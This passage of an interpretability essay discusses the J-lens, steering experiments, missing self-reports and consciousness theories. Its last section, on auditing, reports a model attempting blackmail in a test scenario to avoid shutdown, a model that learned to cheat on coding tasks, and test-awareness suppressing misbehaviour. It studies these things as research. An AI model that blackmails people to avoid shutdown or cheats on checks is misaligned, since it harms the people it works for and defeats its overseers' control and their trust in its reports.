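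A stronger version of the objection is that any behaviour can serve as an answer. If someone asks a steered model which button it would press, its reply reveals the steering. We can call a direction silent relative to a set of questions if steering along it changes none of the answers. No influential direction is then silent relative to the set of all possible prompts, because that set includes a prompt on which steering changes the model's behaviour.

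The claim therefore needs a narrower definition of a report. A reasonable one requires the answer to identify the content and to change as the content predicts across several formats. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed both the count that Claude stated and the first letter of that count, so those answers qualify. Pressing "delete" does not qualify, because Ferrara's sadness and random directions sometimes produced the same choice as his pain direction, so an observer couldn't tell from the button press alone which direction had caused it.

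Under this definition, a direction is silent only relative to particular questions, contexts and answer formats, but calling it silent can still be informative. Gurnee and colleagues injected the remainder of a concept vector and asked the right question in a format that worked for the J-space component, but the model still rarely named the concept.

### Five reasons for a missing report

When a steered model fails to report what a vector represents, the simplest explanation is that information in that subspace doesn't reach the computation that produces the answer. There are at least four other explanations. Perhaps nobody asked the model about the content. A later stage may suppress the report, as the gate features in Gemma seem to do. The content may have no short name. Or the model may be able to report the content only after later layers rebuild it somewhere else, such as the J-space.

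Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example of content without a short name in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of three responses that Anthropic invited and published. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia applied the J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in the lens when the model processed ambiguous text, including crossword clues, puns and opening lines of verse.

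The researchers then steered the model away from these tokens. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the unsteered model recognised the pun, while the steered one listed the health benefits of eggs. They picked these replies by hand, but steering also made the model recognise puns, rhymes and requests for wordplay less often over 50 samples per prompt. Ablating the tokens had little effect.

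Nanda suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies represent the same thing, but that a lens built from single tokens can't show it. Such a model could presumably still express the idea in a phrase, so the lack of a short name limits the lens, and experiments that ask for a one-word answer, more than it limits what the model can report in general.

If the subspace lies outside the J-space, four experiments can distinguish between any two of the five explanations. The table gives the result each explanation predicts.

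| Why the report was missing | Ask directly for a one-word name, in several wordings | Ask again with the route to denial weakened | Let the model pick a matching example | Ask directly while clamping the J-space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No route to the answer | no report | no report | no report | no report |
| Nobody asked | report | report | report | report |
| Suppression | no report | report | possibly a report | no report |
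| No short name | no report | no report | report | no report |
| Later layers must rebuild it | report | report | report | no report |

Asking the model directly, for example, distinguishes content it left out because nobody asked from content it suppresses. Clamping distinguishes content that the answer can use directly from content that later layers must first rebuild. A model may still fail to report content when asked directly, either because it suppresses the content or because it has no name for it. Weakening the model's tendency to deny the content helps only with suppression.

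In practice, the results would be harder to interpret. Weakening denial also raises false alarms, so each experiment needs trials without steering. The model might pick a matching example only because the vector makes related words more likely. Several explanations can also apply at once. The explanation that no route exists is the hardest to establish, because it predicts failure in every column, and a badly designed experiment could produce the same result.

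### Information and its representation

Suppose the curve that represents line length passed the two-part test, so that steering along it changed Claude's line breaks but not the line length it states. Nobody has published this result yet, but it would show that Claude can't report from the representation that drives its line breaks. Claude could still access the information by working out the length again from the text.

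It would be misleading to call the count "inaccessible" in that case. "Unreportable from that representation" is clumsier but more accurate.

The distinction matters because two representations of the same fact can disagree. If a line has 46 characters and steering moves the count on the curve to 60, the model might break the line early but still answer 46 when asked for the length. That answer would be correct for the text, but it wouldn't describe the state that caused the line break. In ordinary use the two representations would usually agree, since both come from the same text, so the model could seem to be reporting the cause of its behaviour when it was reporting a second copy.

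Gurnee and colleagues compare their results with higher-order theories of consciousness, which hold that a state is conscious when the system also represents itself as being in that state. Some versions treat this representation as a pointer to the original state. The J-space seems to work differently because it encodes the content again as words, and this separate copy can be wrong even when the original is right.

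The distinction between information and representation largely disappears for states that don't come from the text. When Ferrara added a pain direction during a neutral task, nothing in the prompt indicated that pain was involved, so the model could only have reported it from the steered representation. The same would apply to an intention or preference that the conversation doesn't reveal, and auditors most need accurate self-reports in such cases.

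### Content that the model could voice but doesn't

Conversely, content can be in a reportable form but never appear in the output. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no obviously correct answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. When the model had a clear preference, they wrote the start of its reply, choosing the option it liked less, and let it continue.

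Immediately after the unwanted choice, "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens. It was much weaker when the reply was started with the preferred option, a factual error, or an option that didn't fit a fictional person's stated views. It was also much weaker in the base model.

Yet the model rarely objected. In 88% of cases it argued for the option it had previously rejected, and in 11% it ended its turn. In the one remaining case it backtracked, but only to say that it had no preferences. But when the reply began with a factual error or another person's unlikely choice, the model argued for it only 3% of the time and otherwise nearly always corrected itself or stopped.

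The content was evidently in a form the model can put into words, so the model probably didn't omit it for lack of a way to express it. The model may have left it unsaid because nobody asked, or because it tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have said already. Asking the model right after the choice whether it agreed would help distinguish these explanations.

"BUT" is also weak evidence of an objection. It may represent a contrast the model was ready to write rather than its preference for the other option. Other words of conflict, including "false" and "despite", also appeared in the control conditions. Swapping or ablating "BUT" would show whether it affects what the model argues next.

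Gurnee and colleagues found other unvoiced content when they told a chat model not to think about a concept while copying a sentence. The model copied the sentence perfectly, but the concept nearly always appeared in the lens. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials, and "damn" in 82%. In the base model, the figures were 17% and 30%. The words appeared in neither model when the instruction was to think about the concept. The researchers tentatively suggest that the chat model was monitoring its own thinking, but they acknowledge that the instruction itself might have produced the words, whether or not the suppression failed.

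### Comparisons with people

Gurnee and colleagues compare line wrapping to blindsight, because a character count affects the model's output without entering the format the model reports from. But people with blindsight deny seeing an object when asked about it, while Claude gives the right count. Line wrapping is more like a habit that one could also describe on request. Ferrara's pain direction is closer to blindsight, because the model failed to name pain even when asked.

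Even in blindsight, a person may have some awareness of an object they deny seeing. They may have weak evidence that something is there but say "yes" only when they are very sure. To model this with signal detection theory, suppose the evidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 when nothing is there and on 1.5 when something is. A person who says "yes" only when the evidence exceeds 3 will report 7% of real objects and almost never raise a false alarm. But if they have to choose which of two places contains the object, and pick the one with more evidence, they will be right 86% of the time.

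A cautious threshold can therefore produce frequent denials alongside good guesses without any separate unconscious process. It can also produce some of the results from concept injection. Ablating Gemma's refusal direction raised both detection and false alarms. Sensitivity, usually measured as the distance between the two bell curves, was about 1.8 after the ablation. If the original model's true false-alarm rate was 0.1%, which could easily have been measured as zero, its sensitivity was also about 1.8. The ablation may therefore have made the model less cautious without improving its access to the vector.

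The avoidance test that Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude is one way to tell caution from a lack of access. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache recommend this kind of exclusion test in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) and cite a 2008 study that applied it to blindsight. A person with weak but usable evidence about an object's location should be able to avoid pointing there. If the evidence influences their pointing in a way they can't control, they may point there more often than they would with no evidence.

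Claude did something similar when the early ablation of "France" made it say the word more often despite being told not to. Caution can't explain this, because it would have made the model say the word less often. The remaining representation of France could still influence the output, but the model was worse at using it to follow the instruction.

People also give confident reports that don't match their behaviour. Dehaene and Naccache mention visual illusions that change how large an object looks and what people say about it, but not necessarily how they reach for it. The Spanish passage is a close parallel, since the swap made Claude call the language French while it went on writing Spanish. They also mention choice blindness, in which people don't notice that the outcome of a decision isn't the one they chose. Claude's defence of its rejected options looks similar in its output, but "BUT"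 in the lens suggests that the model registered the mismatch in some form.

A report can also be wrong about how the model reached its answer. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work by Anthropic in which a model's explanation of how it had added two numbers had little to do with its computation. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made a similar argument about people's explanations of their own behaviour. Such a mistake doesn't show that the numbers themselves were unreportable, because a model may be able to state the content of a representation without having access to the process that uses it.

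### What the outside experts conclude

Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the global neuronal workspace theory, which describes the brain as a collection of specialised processors that work in parallel. Information becomes conscious when the brain selects it and broadcasts it to all of them, including those that produce speech. On this theory, it is normal for information to influence behaviour unconsciously, without the person being able to report it, because one processor is enough to influence behaviour, while a report requires the broadcast.

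They consider the J-space a close functional match for this workspace, with important differences. A transformer lacks the feedback loops that sustain activity in the brain, and it is unclear whether the limits on the J-space resemble human ones. At their suggestion, Anthropic tested an analogue of trace conditioning, a kind of learning that involves a gap between two stimuli and requires awareness in people. In the model's version, the first word of a sequence determines the last, and the number of distracting words between them varies. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space impaired the model's predictions across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent. If this result holds, steering that the model cannot report may be easier to find in behaviour that depends on very recent text.

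Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long start from Ned Block's 1995 definition of access consciousness. A state is access conscious if its content is freely available for reasoning and for the rational control of action, including reporting. A state that influences action through only a single routine is therefore not access conscious. Block worried that scientists who rely on reports measure access when they want to measure experience, and that people may have experiences they can't report. Others, including Naccache, think consciousness is nothing more than access.

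Butlin and colleagues accept that Claude has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with. They are less sure that these form a single stream with shared mechanisms. Some representations might be accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, with little connection between them. The J-lens would still find both, since it detects anything that promotes future words. If accessibility is divided this way, no single boundary separates what the model can report from what it can't, and researchers would have to test each kind of question separately.

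Butlin and colleagues also distinguish the J-space from a hypothetical "W-space", the set of representations that actually functions as a workspace. The W-space might include directions that have no matching J-lens vector, such as one for "sheepdog" or for a dog as the agent of an action. They call the paper the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models to come from research on the models' internals, but they remain very uncertain whether the models have experiences.

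Nanda is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in something like a working memory, but has no strong opinion on whether it resembles a global workspace. His team's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B had mixed results. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and the results on multilingual prompts replicated. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, and he thinks this could be because his team made mistakes or because the model is less capable. On multi-hop questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, perhaps because the questions were too easy. The separation between reportable and other content may therefore be less clear in other models than in Claude.

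Gurnee and colleagues regard the J-space as an approximation to the model's workspace and do not claim that it completely maps what the model can access. They take no position on subjective experience.

### What self-reports and lens readings can tell an auditor

A model that reports a harmful intention gives an auditor something to investigate, but a denial is compatible with all five explanations for a missing report. Even a detailed self-description doesn't show that a model is reading its own state. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated the most active J-lens vectors in the earlier part of the J-space, three Claude models described their own experience in a flatter, more mechanical way, and did the same when describing a person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. Vivid language about experience therefore seems to depend on the J-space whoever is being described.

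The lens can reveal what a self-report leaves out. In one audit, Opus 4.5 received invented search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. The model ignored them and wrote about made-up progress in interpretability. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" over the search results, which suggests that the model took the results for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through planted text. Nanda says he wouldn't have thought of this explanation from reading the conversation.

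In another audit, Sonnet 4.5 managed a company's email and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". When Gurnee and colleagues ablated the vectors for words that indicate a test, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

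Nanda points out that the ablation may only have stopped the model from writing words such as "test", and that what the model writes affects what it does next. He still thinks the effect is probably real to some extent, because the unablated model never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 runs where it didn't mention a test. Those runs would have included about four attempts at the rate seen under ablation.

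A suspicious reading doesn't prove that a model will misbehave. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to four versions of a model from an experiment on cheating in coding tasks. On ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in the readings for the version that had learned to cheat. They were already common in an earlier version that had trained on documents describing such cheating but hadn't yet learned to do it through reinforcement learning. On prompts that didn't involve coding, the lens showed no sign of deception in any version, so an auditor who tested only general conversation would have missed the problem.

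Nanda therefore expects the lens to be better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them. He also expects many false positives and doesn't think it will reliably flag everything important. Gurnee and colleagues likewise don't claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient. A plan might depend on a concept with no one-token name, and a harmful behaviour that training has reinforced often enough might become as automatic as line wrapping.

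Researchers could test this last possibility by training a model on a harmless stand-in for misconduct, saving copies as the behaviour becomes more practised, and ablating the relevant J-lens vectors in each copy. If the ablation stops the behaviour in early copies but not in later ones, the behaviour has stopped depending on those vectors with practice. Asking each copy what it was doing would show whether self-reports fail at the same stage of training.
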